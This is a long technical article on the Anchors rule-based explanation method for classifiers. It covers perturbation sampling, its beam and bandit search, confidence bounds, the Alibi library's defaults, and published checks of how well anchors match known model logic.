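An image has too many pixels for rules about single pixels to be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide it into superpixels, which are patches of neighboring, similar pixels. Each condition in a rule keeps one patch unchanged. To create a test input, they keep the patches in the rule and superimpose another picture over the rest. When they used this method to explain why the image classifier Inception-V3 labeled a photograph "beagle", the anchor consisted of several parts of the dog.

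The test images included parts of the beagle under water, in the sky and attached to a human body, and the network was still more than 90 percent confident that these were beagles. Ribeiro and colleagues call the images "admittedly bizarre" and the distribution "quite unrealistic", but they found the result informative because it showed that legs, for example, matter less to the network than people would expect. This seems right, since a strange test image can show that the model ignores something, but we can't learn much about ordinary photographs from the share of strange images that keep the label.

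Alibi's default is again milder. According to Seldon's *anchor image*, each patch outside the rule has a 0.5 probability of being hidden, and a hidden patch is filled with the average of its own pixels. The user can supply other pictures to replace the hidden patches instead. By default, about half of the patches outside the rule remain visible, so parts of the dog that the rule doesn't mention can still support the prediction, as the leftover words in a review can.

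### Filling the gaps with a generative model

In their 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues list realistic perturbation distributions as an open problem. A good distribution must vary the input enough to reveal the model's behavior, while changing only parts that people can understand. They write that finding one "remains a challenge" in some domains, and that their image explanations "cannot be used for comparison of explanations across images".

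David, Keane and Noh (2019) argue in *GANchors* that a patchwork of two real photographs is usually an outlier that the classifier has never been trained to handle, so its predictions there aren't a trustworthy basis for an explanation. They instead generate test images with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN contains a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second network, which classifies images as real or generated. Training the two against each other teaches the generator to produce images similar to its training data.

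To test a rule, David and colleagues start from random numbers and adjust them step by step until the generated image nearly matches the original in the patches that the rule fixes. They then paste those patches from the original into the generated image. Different starting numbers lead to different images, and testing precision requires this variety.

This is slow, because every test image requires its own optimization. David and colleagues measured the time on MNIST, the handwritten digits, with one test image for each of the ten digits, three runs per image and 15 patches per image:

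| Method | Average minutes per explanation |
|---|---|
| Pasting random images | 0.08 |
| GAN, optimizing a batch of images together | 34.87 |
| The same, with a changed normalization setting | 4.46 |
| GAN with a second network that suggests starting points | 1.62 |

Even the fastest version took about 20 times as long as pasting. Using language models to generate text is also slow. According to the Alibi documentation, choosing the words one at a time takes a lot of computation because each choice depends on the earlier ones. Choosing them all at once is faster but doesn't account for how they fit together, and in the movie example it produced phrases such as "visually flashy but visually opaque". Alibi can save more time by reusing each partly masked sentence for several test inputs, which makes the test inputs less diverse.

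David and colleagues report that realistic sampling can give smaller anchors with higher precision, but in the movie example it made the anchor longer. The two results are compatible because the realistic samplers replaced different methods. In the movie example, the earlier method blanked out words, which removed evidence without adding any against the prediction, and the language model added some. With digits, the earlier method pasted a random image over most of the digit, adding strokes that conflict with it, while a generator that has to match part of a 3 will often complete the 3.

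That also makes the higher precision harder to interpret. If a few strokes are enough for the generator to complete the digit, most test images contain a whole 3, and the classifier predicts "3". The rule then passes partly because of what the generator has learned about digits, much as {premium account} passed because of who holds such accounts. A precision of 0.99 on generated images and one of 0.95 on pasted images are measured under different distributions, so the higher number doesn't mean the rule describes the classifier better.

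## How does the Anchors algorithm search for a rule?

Anchors builds a rule from the bottom up. It starts with the empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and queries the model to find out which conditions are worth adding. The search that Ribeiro and colleagues describe repeats these steps:

1. Extend each rule kept from the previous round by one more condition that is true of the instance. In the first round, the only rule to extend is the empty one.
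2. Discard every extended rule whose coverage is no larger than that of the best anchor found so far.
3. Estimate the precision of the remaining rules from test inputs, and keep the B rules with the highest precision.
4. Test each of these B rules against the threshold τ, drawing more test inputs if the result is unclear.
5. If a rule passes and covers more than the best anchor so far, make it the new best anchor.

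When step 2 leaves no rules, the algorithm returns the best anchor. This procedure is a beam search, and B is the beam width. Ribeiro and colleagues use B = 10. For a record with twelve features and one condition per feature, the second round then has at most 65 candidates, out of 4,096 possible rules.

### Why the search keeps several rules

With B = 1, the search is greedy. It adds the condition that looks best in each round and never reconsiders it. aLIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' forerunner to Anchors, searches this way and stops at the first rule that is precise enough, without comparing coverage.

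A condition that looks good at first can lead to a poor rule. Suppose a bank's model approves a card payment if the card and the shop are both domestic or both foreign. It also approves any small payment by a long-standing customer on a familiar device. All 32 combinations of the five features are equally likely. We want to explain why the model approved a small payment by a long-standing customer on a familiar device, using a domestic card at a domestic shop.

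| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of: long-standing customer, small amount, familiar device | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Either one of: domestic card, domestic shop | 0.5625 | 0.5 |
| Any two of: long-standing customer, small amount, familiar device | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Domestic card, domestic shop | 1 | 0.25 |
| Long-standing customer, small amount, familiar device | 1 | 0.125 |

"Domestic card" is not very informative without "domestic shop", so a greedy search begins with one of the other three conditions. In the second round, adding another of those three raises the precision to 0.75, while adding "domestic card" leaves it at 0.625. The search ends with a rule of three conditions that covers an eighth of all payments. It never evaluates the rule that combines "domestic card" and "domestic shop", which is shorter and covers twice as many payments.

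A beam of width 4 finds the better rule. It keeps the three leading conditions and one of the other two, then combines those two in the next round. But a wider beam requires more queries, and even a beam of 10 can miss a good rule if ten other conditions look more promising at the start.

### Why the search can discard rules by coverage

Adding a condition can never raise a rule's coverage, so once the search has an anchor that covers 25 percent of inputs, it can drop any rule that covers 25 percent or less, along with every rule made by adding conditions to it. In the payment example, every rule with three conditions covers 12.5 percent, so the search stops once it finds the two-condition anchor.

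This pruning needs no model queries, because coverage depends only on the inputs. Seldon's Alibi library draws one set of inputs at the start (10,000 by default) and counts how many satisfy each rule, without querying the model on them.

After finding its first anchor, the search keeps considering every rule with larger coverage, because a longer rule made of common conditions can cover more than a shorter one with a rare condition.

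### Deciding which rule to test next

Most of the running time goes into sampling altered inputs and querying the model on them, according to Yu and colleagues. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice among candidate rules as a multi-armed bandit problem, because testing every candidate on the same number of inputs would use too many queries on obviously poor rules and leave too few for rules that are nearly equal. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown odds. Each candidate rule is an arm. To pull an arm, the algorithm draws one test input under that rule, queries the model, and records 1 if the prediction matches the prediction for the instance being explained and 0 if it doesn't. The rule's precision is the long-run average of these results.

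Kaufmann (2014), in *Minimisation du regret vs. Exploration pure*, explains the two kinds of bandit problem with the example of a doctor who has several treatments of unknown quality. The doctor may want to cure as many patients as possible during the trial, or may only want to identify the best treatment by the end. The second aim, called pure exploration, is the one that fits Anchors, because a query that reveals a bad rule carries no extra penalty.

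For this task Anchors uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for the precision of every rule, running from a lower bound to an upper bound. If only one rule is to survive the round, each step works as follows:

- Find the leader, which is the rule with the highest observed precision.
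- Among the other rules, find the one with the highest upper bound. This is the strongest rival, because it could still turn out to be the best.
- Draw a test input under each of the two and update their intervals.
- Stop once the rival's upper bound is no more than ε above the leader's lower bound.

To keep B rules, KL-LUCB compares the current top B rules with the rest. It samples the top rule with the lowest lower bound and the remaining rule with the highest upper bound, since these two are the most likely to be in the wrong group.

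Under uniform sampling in the loan model from the earlier sections, {high income} has a precision of 0.75 for the approved applicant, and {no debt} and {long history} each have 0.5. Suppose 40 draws under each rule give 30, 21 and 19 matches, respectively. With the bounds given below and a simple 5 percent error level, the lower bound for {high income} is 0.56, and the upper bounds for the other two are 0.71 and 0.66. The gap between 0.71 and 0.56 exceeds a tolerance of 0.1, so the algorithm next draws samples under only {high income} and {no debt}.

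This concentrates the queries on the arms closest to the dividing line. In one of Kaufmann's illustrations with six arms, KL-LUCB pulled the two arms on either side of the line 346 and 330 times, and the two outermost arms only 58 and 72 times. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan compared this strategy with "racing", which samples all the remaining arms equally and eliminates them one by one, and found strong evidence for choosing the arms adaptively.

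The search needs the tolerance ε because two rules may have exactly the same precision, and then no number of draws can rank them. Aziz, Anderton and colleagues (2018), in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence*, note that finding an arm near the best one can take significantly fewer draws than finding the best. For two equal rules, the number of draws grows with 1/ε², so raising ε from 0.1 to 0.15 saves more than half of them. However, the tolerance also means that the search may keep a rule whose precision is up to ε below the best available.

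### The confidence bounds

The intervals rest on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can tell two probability distributions apart. For yes-or-no results with probabilities p and q, it is

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is 0 when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. Let p̂ be the share of matches among the N test inputs drawn so far under a rule. Kaufmann gives the lower bound L and the upper bound U as

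L = the smallest q between 0 and p̂ with N · d(p̂, q) ≤ β

U = the largest q between p̂ and 1 with N · d(p̂, q) ≤ β

The interval contains every precision that isn't clearly inconsistent with the observed share, and β sets how inconsistent a value must be to be excluded. The interval shrinks as N grows. The equations for the bounds usually have no simple solution, so Alibi finds each bound by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

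aLIME used an older tool, Hoeffding bounds, whose width depends on the number of draws but not on the observed share. The newer bounds are tighter near 0 and 1, and a search for rules with 95 percent precision spends much of its effort near 1. Suppose 95 of 100 test inputs match and β is 3. A Hoeffding interval runs from 0.83 to 1, while the Kullback–Leibler interval runs from 0.88 to 0.99. Kaufmann's slides sum up the comparison by saying that the Kullback–Leibler intervals "are always better".

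The value of β has to allow for the fact that KL-LUCB looks at many rules many times, which gives chance more opportunities to mislead it. For K arms at step t, Kaufmann uses

β(t, δ) = ln(k₁ K tᵅ / δ)

where α is greater than 1 and k₁ is greater than 1 + 1/(α − 1). Alibi sets α to 1.1 and k₁ to 405.5 and adds a further logarithmic term. With 12 candidate rules and δ = 0.1, its β starts at about 13. For one rule and one look, β would be ln(1/δ), or 2.3.

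### What it costs to accept a rule

The best-ranked rule may not be an anchor, so in step 4 the algorithm keeps sampling a rule until its lower bound rises above τ, which makes it an anchor, or its upper bound falls below τ, which rules it out.

We can estimate how many draws a rule needs by ignoring the correction for repeated checks and setting β to ln(1/δ), which is about 3 when δ is 0.05. If every test input so far has matched, p̂ is 1 and the lower bound simplifies to δ^(1/N), which passes 0.95 at the 59th draw. A direct calculation gives the same number, since a rule with a precision of 0.95 would match on 59 draws in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5 percent.

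A single failure makes the test longer. If the observed share is close to the true precision p, the test needs roughly ln(1/δ) / d(p, τ) draws. For τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| True precision | Draws needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 14 | Rejected |
| 0.90 | 145 | Rejected |
| 0.94 | 3,000 | Rejected |
| 0.955 | 11,000 | Accepted |
| 0.96 | 2,700 | Accepted |
| 0.97 | 610 | Accepted |
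| 0.99 | 120 | Accepted |
| 1 | 59 | Accepted |

Rules with precision near the threshold τ take many samples to test, because distinguishing 95.5 percent from 95 percent requires a very large sample. Near τ, d(p, τ) is approximately (p − τ)² / (2τ(1 − τ)), so halving the distance to the threshold requires about four times as many samples. If a rule's precision is exactly τ, the test may never end.

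Lowering δ, the allowed chance of error, adds far fewer draws than tightening the tolerance for what counts as close enough. The number of draws grows only with ln(1/δ), so going from a 5 percent to a 1 percent chance of error adds about half as many again. A user who wants faster explanations therefore gains more by loosening the tolerance than by accepting a higher chance of error.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in the ranking step, where KL-LUCB may need a very large number of samples to separate two candidates. They suggest increasing ε or δ, or capping the number of samples. They report that every explanation in their paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes to compute.

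### Published settings and working software

The published settings are B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, with τ = 0.95. Ribeiro and colleagues call them reasonable values and leave an analysis of how much they matter to future work. Alibi's general search function, which Seldon's *anchor base* documents, has the same ε and δ but a beam width of 1. For tabular data, Seldon's *anchor tabular* lists looser values again:

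| Setting | 2018 paper | Alibi, tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Precision threshold, τ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Beam width, B | 10 | 1 |
| Tolerance in ranking, ε | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Failure probability, δ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Test inputs drawn per rule at each step | 1 | 100 |

Alibi's default search is therefore greedy, and in the payment example it would return the three-condition rule. Users can widen the beam, but this requires more queries. The setting names are easy to confuse, because Alibi's "tau" option sets the ranking tolerance ε, while "threshold" sets the precision threshold τ.

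The Alibi software also uses a looser test, accepting a rule if its observed precision is at least τ and its lower bound is above τ − 0.05. With a threshold of 0.95, the lower bound only has to pass 0.90. If 97 percent of the test inputs match, one batch of 100 is enough, compared with about 610 draws for the strict test at δ = 0.05. The margin also prevents the endless sampling that could occur when a rule's precision is exactly at the threshold. But a user who reads "95 percent precision" may have a rule whose precision the test has only confirmed to be above 90 percent.

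When a rule's observed precision is below the threshold τ, Alibi draws more test inputs only if the upper bound on the precision reaches τ + 0.05, which is 1 at the default τ of 0.95. The upper bound can't reach 1 once a test input has failed, so at this setting Alibi neither accepts the rule nor tests it further, even if the shortfall could easily be due to chance. A rule with a true precision of 0.97 has about an 8 percent chance of an observed precision below 0.95 in a batch of 100.

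Alibi tests the empty rule first and holds it to a stricter standard than other rules. Its lower bound must exceed τ without the margin, and the code stops sampling well before it can settle a borderline case. With the default settings for tables, at least 99 of the first 100 inputs must match. If a model assigns 97 percent of all inputs to one class, the search should return the empty rule for that class, but the rule passes only about 20 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the search continues and will probably return a condition that makes no real difference to the prediction.

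Alibi saves some queries by reusing results. When it extends a rule, it finds the test inputs it has already drawn that also satisfy the new condition and counts them toward the new rule's precision. If no rule passes at any length, the code returns the rule with the highest precision among all those it kept across rounds. Seldon's description of the tabular explainer says instead that the software returns the one with the highest coverage. According to the Alibi documentation, the output also includes the precision and coverage of the partial rules, so a user can see how much each condition contributed.

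According to Lopardo and colleagues, the official Anchors code for text looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough, whereas the paper's method looks for the one with the largest coverage. Measuring coverage for text can take a lot of computation, and it may be impossible if no collection of documents is available when the model makes its prediction. Length is a fair substitute because shorter rules usually cover more.

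Lopardo and colleagues also point out that the official code isn't designed to return the best anchor. When the model is confident, several rules may pass, and the code picks one at random, so two runs on the same review can highlight different words. Alibi's tabular explainer lets the user fix the random seed, which makes a run repeatable but doesn't improve the chosen rule.

### Reusing earlier rules

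The searches described so far all start from the empty rule, even if the algorithm has just explained a nearly identical input. MAnchors, proposed by Yu and colleagues, stores each input it explains from scratch, along with an intermediate rule whose precision has reached 0.8 but not yet 0.95. This rule has few conditions, so it is more likely than the finished anchor to be useful for other inputs.

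When a new input arrives, MAnchors looks for the most similar input in its memory. If none is similar enough, it runs the ordinary search and stores the result. If it finds one, it adapts the stored rule in two stages:

- The "horizontal transformation" replaces each condition with the most similar feature of the new input. For example, the rule for "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" contains the word "best". For "He was really nice today and helped me a lot", the closest match is "nice". A small number of test inputs then serves to remove conditions that contribute little.
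- The "vertical transformation" continues the ordinary search from this adapted rule, adding conditions until the precision reaches 0.95.

MAnchors measures the similarity of numbers by their difference, of words by the distance between their representations in a language model, and of image patches by the representations that the explained model gives them.

Yu and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,600 income records, 2,100 short film reviews and 2,000 images:

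| Model and task | Anchors, seconds | MAnchors, seconds | Speed-up | Fewer test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, income | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76× | 46% |
| Neural network, income | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87× | 51% |
| Random forest, income | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11× | 54% |
| Random forest, reviews | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69× | 32% |
| YOLOv8, images | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92× | 47% |
| Llama 3 (8B), reviews | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74× | 87% |

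They attribute the smaller gains partly to faster models, for which sampling takes up less of the total time. The table gives this explanation little support, because the speed-up in every row is close to what the reduction in test inputs alone would produce. The gains differ mainly because MAnchors avoided far more sampling with Llama than with the other models. It is unclear why, since MAnchors saved only 32 percent with the random forest, which classified the same reviews.

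The faster search gives somewhat worse rules. For Llama, precision stayed nearly the same, because the search continues until the rule reaches the threshold, but average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and average rule length grew from 4.34 conditions to 5.39. These changes are right at the limits Yu and colleagues allowed when tuning their settings for speed, which were 10 percent for coverage and 25 percent for length. With another language model, Gemma-2-2B, MAnchors was 4.56 times as fast on film reviews, but coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13, a loss of almost a quarter. On news articles it was 2.91 times as fast, and coverage fell only from 0.50 to 0.48.

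The loss has the same cause as the weakness of greedy search. If the stored input isn't similar enough to the new input, the adapted rule contains conditions that don't suit the new input, and the vertical transformation can only add more conditions to compensate. Users can require a closer match, but then fewer inputs benefit from the memory. The explanation of an input also depends on which inputs the system explained before it.

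In this comparison, Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6 and describe this as the default for Anchors, but the 2018 paper uses 0.05 and Alibi uses 0.05 or 0.1. If δ has its usual meaning, a rule needs only a 40 percent chance of meeting the precision threshold, and accepting it takes about a sixth of the draws required at δ = 0.05. The timings for both methods may therefore be lower than they would be with the published settings.

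MAnchors is useful mainly to someone who has many similar inputs to explain and a slow or expensive model. Its memory took up only about 3 megabytes on average in these tests, and filling it took up to 100 inputs per category. It doesn't help with a single explanation, because the first search always starts from the empty rule.

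## What does Anchors report when the model's logic is already known?

We can check an explanation of a very simple model because, unlike with a large neural network, we know the right answer. We can write down the model's rule, work out which features are enough for a prediction, run Anchors as if the model were a black box, and compare its output with those features.

We can check an explanation against the features that determine the outcome in the world or against those that determine the model's prediction. The two can differ if the model has learned a false pattern. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes this distinction for attribution methods. Anchors explains the model, so we should judge it by the features that determine the prediction.

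### An exhaustive version of the search

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, worked out mathematically what Anchors should return for simple text classifiers. They leave out the beam search and study an exhaustive version, which considers every non-empty set of words in the document and chooses among them in steps:

1. Keep the sets whose precision is at least 0.95.
2. Of these, keep the shortest.
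3. Of these, keep the ones with the highest precision.
4. If several are left, pick one at random.

The official code's default "UNK" sampler generates the test inputs. For these classifiers, it in effect deletes each word outside the rule with probability one half, deciding separately for each occurrence of a repeated word.

The exhaustive version uses the true precision of each set, which the software can only estimate. Lopardo and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimates don't change the choice if the best set is clearly ahead. At a threshold of 0.95, their proof requires the best set to have a precision of at least 0.9875, the other sets left after step 2 to have at most 0.9625, and every estimate to be within 0.0125 of the true value. By their formula, getting all the estimates for an 11-word review that accurate with 95 percent probability takes about 36,000 test inputs per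 set. Anchors usually draws far fewer, so the proof doesn't cover the software as people usually run it.

A direct comparison gives better support. Lopardo and colleagues ran the exhaustive version with estimated precisions alongside the official code and measured the overlap between the two anchors. Overlap is the number of words the anchors share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The overlap was complete for two rule-based models. For a logistic regression, a perceptron and a random forest, it was 0.87 to 0.93 on restaurant reviews, which average 11 words, and 0.68 to 0.75 on Yelp reviews, which average 133.

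### Models that check for certain words

One example is a model that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", a rule that fixes only "good" has a precision of 0.5, because "very" remains in half of the test inputs. The exhaustive version therefore returns {"very", "good"}, which matches the model's rule.

The explanation changes if the reviewer repeats "very" enough times. If the word occurs m times, at least one copy survives with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, which is 0.9375 for m = 4 and 0.969 for m = 5. Only the second value is above the threshold, so at the fifth "very" the word drops out of the explanation, leaving only {"good"}. Lopardo and colleagues saw the same switch in 100 runs of the official code, with some variation between runs.

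In general, the precision of a rule for such a model is the product of 1 − 2⁻ᵐ over all the required words that the rule leaves out, where m is the number of times each word occurs. A rule can leave out one word that occurs five times and another that occurs six times, since 0.969 × 0.984 is 0.954, but not two that occur five times each, since the product is then 0.938.

The model makes no distinction between one "very" and five, so the change comes entirely from the sampler. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) calls this behavior undesirable, especially since users don't control how many repetitions make a word disappear from the anchor. LIME avoids the problem by deleting all copies of a word together, and it gives "very" and "good" the same weight however often they occur. The rule {"good"} does meet Anchors'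 own definition, since it keeps the prediction in 97 percent of the test inputs. But a reader who applies it to a new review that contains "good" but not "very" will predict the wrong label.

A second model labels a review positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, the exhaustive version always returns {"good"}, the only single word with a precision of 1. Lopardo and colleagues call this satisfying because it is the shortest rule that guarantees the prediction. Lopardo and Garreau had earlier been less satisfied with the same result, since all three words seem important to the decision and LIME gives weight to each. Which view is right depends on whether the user wants to know which words were enough for this prediction or all the words the model uses. Anchors shows only which words were enough, so it would also return {"good"} for a model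 that uses only that word.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier adds up a score and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. The classifiers in this analysis use TF-IDF features, which multiply the number of times a word occurs in the document by a factor that is larger for rarer words. If Nⱼ of the N documents in the collection contain word j, this factor is

vⱼ = ln((N + 1)/(Nⱼ + 1)) + 1

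With a coefficient λⱼ for each word, every occurrence of word j adds λⱼvⱼ to the score. Suppose the document contains the word mⱼ times and the rule fixes aⱼ of those occurrences. Each of the others survives with probability one half, so the score of a test input has this mean and variance, where λ₀ is the constant part of the score:

μ = λ₀ + ½ Σ λⱼvⱼ(mⱼ + aⱼ)

σ² = ¼ Σ λⱼ²vⱼ²(mⱼ − aⱼ)

A sum of many independent terms is approximately normally distributed, so the precision is close to Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Fixing one more occurrence of a positive word raises the mean μ by λⱼvⱼ/2 and reduces the variance σ². The larger λⱼvⱼ is, the more this increases the precision.

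Lopardo and colleagues prove that, when this approximation replaces the true precision, the exhaustive version selects only words that count toward the prediction. It starts with the word that has the largest λⱼvⱼ, fixes its occurrences, and continues through the words in decreasing order of λⱼvⱼ until the precision is high enough. The proof requires λ₀ to be greater than minus half the document's original score.

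The ranking favors rare words. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, vⱼ is about 5.5 for a word found in 10 of them and 1.9 for a word found in 400, so the rarer word ranks higher unless its coefficient is much smaller. The objective in the 2018 paper favors common words instead, because it maximizes coverage and common words cover more reviews.

The ranking also doesn't depend on how often a word occurs. Suppose "great" occurs once and adds 3 to the score, "good" occurs five times and adds 1 each time, and λ₀ is −2. The five copies of "good" contribute more in total, but the anchor is {"great"}, because fixing "great" gives a precision of 1, while fixing one "good" gives 0.84.

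The normal approximation requires that every word have a nonzero coefficient and that the rule fix at most half the words in the document, because otherwise too few random terms remain. Lopardo and colleagues consider the second condition harmless, since nobody could make sense of an explanation that highlights most of a text. Their bound on the error is weak. For a document with d distinct words, it is 7.15/√d multiplied by factors that grow when the words' weights or counts are unequal. Even in the best case, the bound falls below 0.05 only for documents with more than 20,000 distinct words. The main support for the approximation comes from their simulations, in which it fits well even for short documents.

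They also compared the prediction with the official code. They trained logistic regressions on three sets of reviews, ran Anchors ten times on each review that the model labeled positive, and measured the overlap between the anchor and the same number of words from the top of the λⱼvⱼ ranking:

| Reviews | All positive predictions | Model's probability below 0.85 | Below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
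| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| IMDB (films) | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Lopardo and colleagues say that these results confirm the theory, which is fair for the uncertain predictions. But over all positive predictions on Yelp and IMDB, the overlap is only about a third. The official code has no equivalent of step 3. For a confident prediction, it picks at random among many passing rules, so the anchor's words are often not the most influential. In a similar experiment, Lopardo and Garreau found that LIME identified the most important words better than Anchors did, though they acknowledge that an anchor only has to be sufficient.

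The linear result also applies roughly to neural networks. Lopardo and colleagues replaced λⱼ with the gradient, which measures how quickly the network's output changes with the word's feature. For networks of 3, 10 and 20 layers, the average overlap over all positive predictions was between 0.45 and 0.76. In a small test with 50 restaurant reviews and the 3-layer network, they used the language model BERT to choose the replacement words. The overlap was 0.83, but the anchors were longer and the running time was ten times as long.

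### Features the model never uses

An explanation shouldn't include a word that the model ignores, and Lopardo and colleagues prove that the exhaustive version of Anchors never includes one. Removing an ignored word from a rule leaves its precision unchanged, because the sampler treats each word independently and the test inputs therefore differ only in a word that has no effect. The new rule is shorter, so it ranks higher in step 2.

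This argument fails if fixing one feature changes the others. In an earlier example that used real records, {premium account} was an anchor for a model that ignored bank accounts. The argument also fails unless the rule contains at least one other word, because the exhaustive version doesn't allow the empty rule. If a model labels every review positive, each single word has a precision of 1, and step 4 picks one that the model ignores.

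The official code violates the property in less extreme cases. Lopardo and colleagues gave a logistic model a coefficient of zero for the word "indie" and arbitrary coefficients for all other words, then ran Anchors 100 times on one review. "Indie" appears in 4 of the 10 most frequent anchors. These four were still uncommon, but a user who saw one would wrongly conclude that the word mattered.

Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that the search procedure is entirely responsible for this failure. However, they note that the exhaustive version loses the property when it uses estimated precisions, so sampling error alone can cause it. Suppose {"great"} has a true precision of 0.955. With 100 test inputs, its estimate falls below the 0.95 threshold about 30 percent of the time. {"great", "indie"} has the same true precision but is tested on different inputs, so it can pass when {"great"} fails.

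Skipping step 3 makes the problem worse. In the earlier example of a review with five negative words, a rule with one irrelevant word had a precision of almost 0.97, while a rule with any one of the negative words has a precision of 1. The exhaustive version would choose a negative word, but the official code may return the irrelevant one. In these cases the definition leads to the right word, and the errors come from how the software estimates precision and chooses among the rules that pass.

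The same thing happens on a larger scale in tables with many useless features. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, generated data in which three features determine the class and 99 others are noise. They trained a random forest that separated the classes almost perfectly and explained 1,000 of its predictions. The anchors averaged 10 conditions. Of the features in them, 48 percent were irrelevant, and they omitted 20 percent of the relevant ones. Amoukou and Brunel's own method averaged 2 conditions, with 3 percent irrelevant features and no relevant ones omitted, but it uses the structure of the forest, so it is not a black-box method.

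For two nearly identical cases, Anchors returned five-condition rules that shared only one condition. One rule included three noise features and the other included two. A likely cause is that the search compares so many useless conditions in each round that one of them often looks best by luck. Features count as noise here if they don't determine the data, so the forest may still have learned to use some of them, but it is too accurate to depend on them much.

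### Decision trees

In a decision tree, each input follows one path of yes-or-no tests from the root to a leaf, which gives the prediction. We can therefore compute a rule's precision exactly when all inputs are equally likely. For each path, we count the inputs that satisfy the rule and follow that path by multiplying the numbers of values the features can still take. The precision is the total for the paths that give the prediction being explained, divided by the total for all paths.

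Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, used this count to check Anchors on trees with a maximum depth of 16. They explained up to 500 predictions per dataset at the default threshold of 0.95, once with the original training data and once with uniformly sampled data, so that the inputs Anchors tested would match the distribution used in the count. "Off path" is the average share of the features in an anchor that the tree doesn't test on the path the instance takes.

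| Dataset | Training data: features | Off path | Precision | Uniform data: features | Off path | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.0 | 26.8% | 76.8% | 10.0 | 29.4% | 93.7% |
| Dermatology | 4.8 | 58.1% | 32.9% | 13.1 | 43.2% | 87.2% |
| Chess endgames (kr-vs-kp) | 7.9 | 44.8% | 69.4% | 3.6 | 16.6% | 97.3% |
| Letter | 13.2 | 43.1% | 71.3% | 13.7 | 47.3% | 66.3% |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 55.4% | 33.6% | 19.2 | 66.0% | 75.0% |
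| Spambase | 6.3 | 65.3% | 63.3% | 28.0 | 86.2% | 65.3% |
| Texture | 16.5 | 80.6% | 32.2% | 17.5 | 84.4% | 31.6% |

The low precisions in the runs with training data are weak evidence against Anchors, because it estimated precision on one distribution and precision was then counted on another. The runs with uniform data are a fairer test, and in those the average precision reached 95 percent on only one of the seven datasets. The way Anchors combines records can't explain the low precision in these runs, because overwriting values and selecting real records give the same distribution when the features are independent.

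Binning is a more likely cause, since a bin can contain values that follow different branches of the tree. Sampling error and the limits of the search may also contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. The measurement is also mismatched, because the count fixes each feature at the instance's exact value, while an anchor may only confine it to a range.

An off-path feature can belong in a good explanation, so the off-path figures should be interpreted with care. The loan model from the earlier sections can be written as a tree that tests income first, then debt, and then credit history only for people with debt. For an applicant with high income and no debt, the tree never tests credit history. But {high income, long history} still guarantees approval, even though credit history, one of its two features, is off the path.

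Even so, the features on the path always guarantee the prediction. In the texture data, the average path has 6.6 tests, while the anchors from uniform data contained an average of 17.5 features and kept the prediction less than a third of the time. Izza and colleagues also computed the smallest sets of path features with a precision of at least 95 percent, which averaged between 3.7 and 8.0 features across the seven datasets. Finding these sets requires access to the tree, which Anchors doesn't have. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) describes a comparable check for boosted trees.

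### What an anchor tells us about an unknown tree

We can also ask how much of a tree's behavior we can infer from an anchor if we know only that the model is a tree. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if, on a finite sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the original prediction alone would have allowed.

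An anchor with a precision below 1 is provably uninformative if the tree can be arbitrarily deep. For any finite set of other inputs and any labels for them, a deep enough tree can give each input its own tiny leaf with the chosen label and set the rest of its leaves so that the rule has exactly the stated precision. The anchor therefore can't rule out any combination of predictions for those inputs.

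An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative, because it fixes the prediction throughout a region. Any anchor for a tree of limited depth is also informative, because the tree has too few leaves to make an exception for every input. But the proof for depth K uses samples of about 2ᴷ inputs, or 65,536 for a depth of 16. These results concern what an anchor rules out with certainty. If a rule has 95 percent precision, a random input from the same distribution that satisfies the rule still has a 95 percent chance of getting the same prediction, however deep the tree is.

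## What exactly does the Anchors guarantee cover?

Ribeiro and colleagues require an anchor to have a precision of at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Their settings, τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, produce two 95 percent figures with different meanings. The threshold τ means that the model should give at least 95 in 100 inputs drawn under the rule the same prediction as the instance. The test of whether a rule meets this threshold uses a limited number of draws, so it can be wrong, and δ limits the probability of that error to 5 percent.

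### What is random and what is fixed

The model, the instance, the perturbation distribution D and the threshold are all fixed before the search begins, so each rule has one true precision, which either reaches 0.95 or doesn't. Only the draws are random, and a second run may accept a rule that the first run rejected. δ limits how often the random draws lead the search to accept a rule whose true precision is below 0.95.

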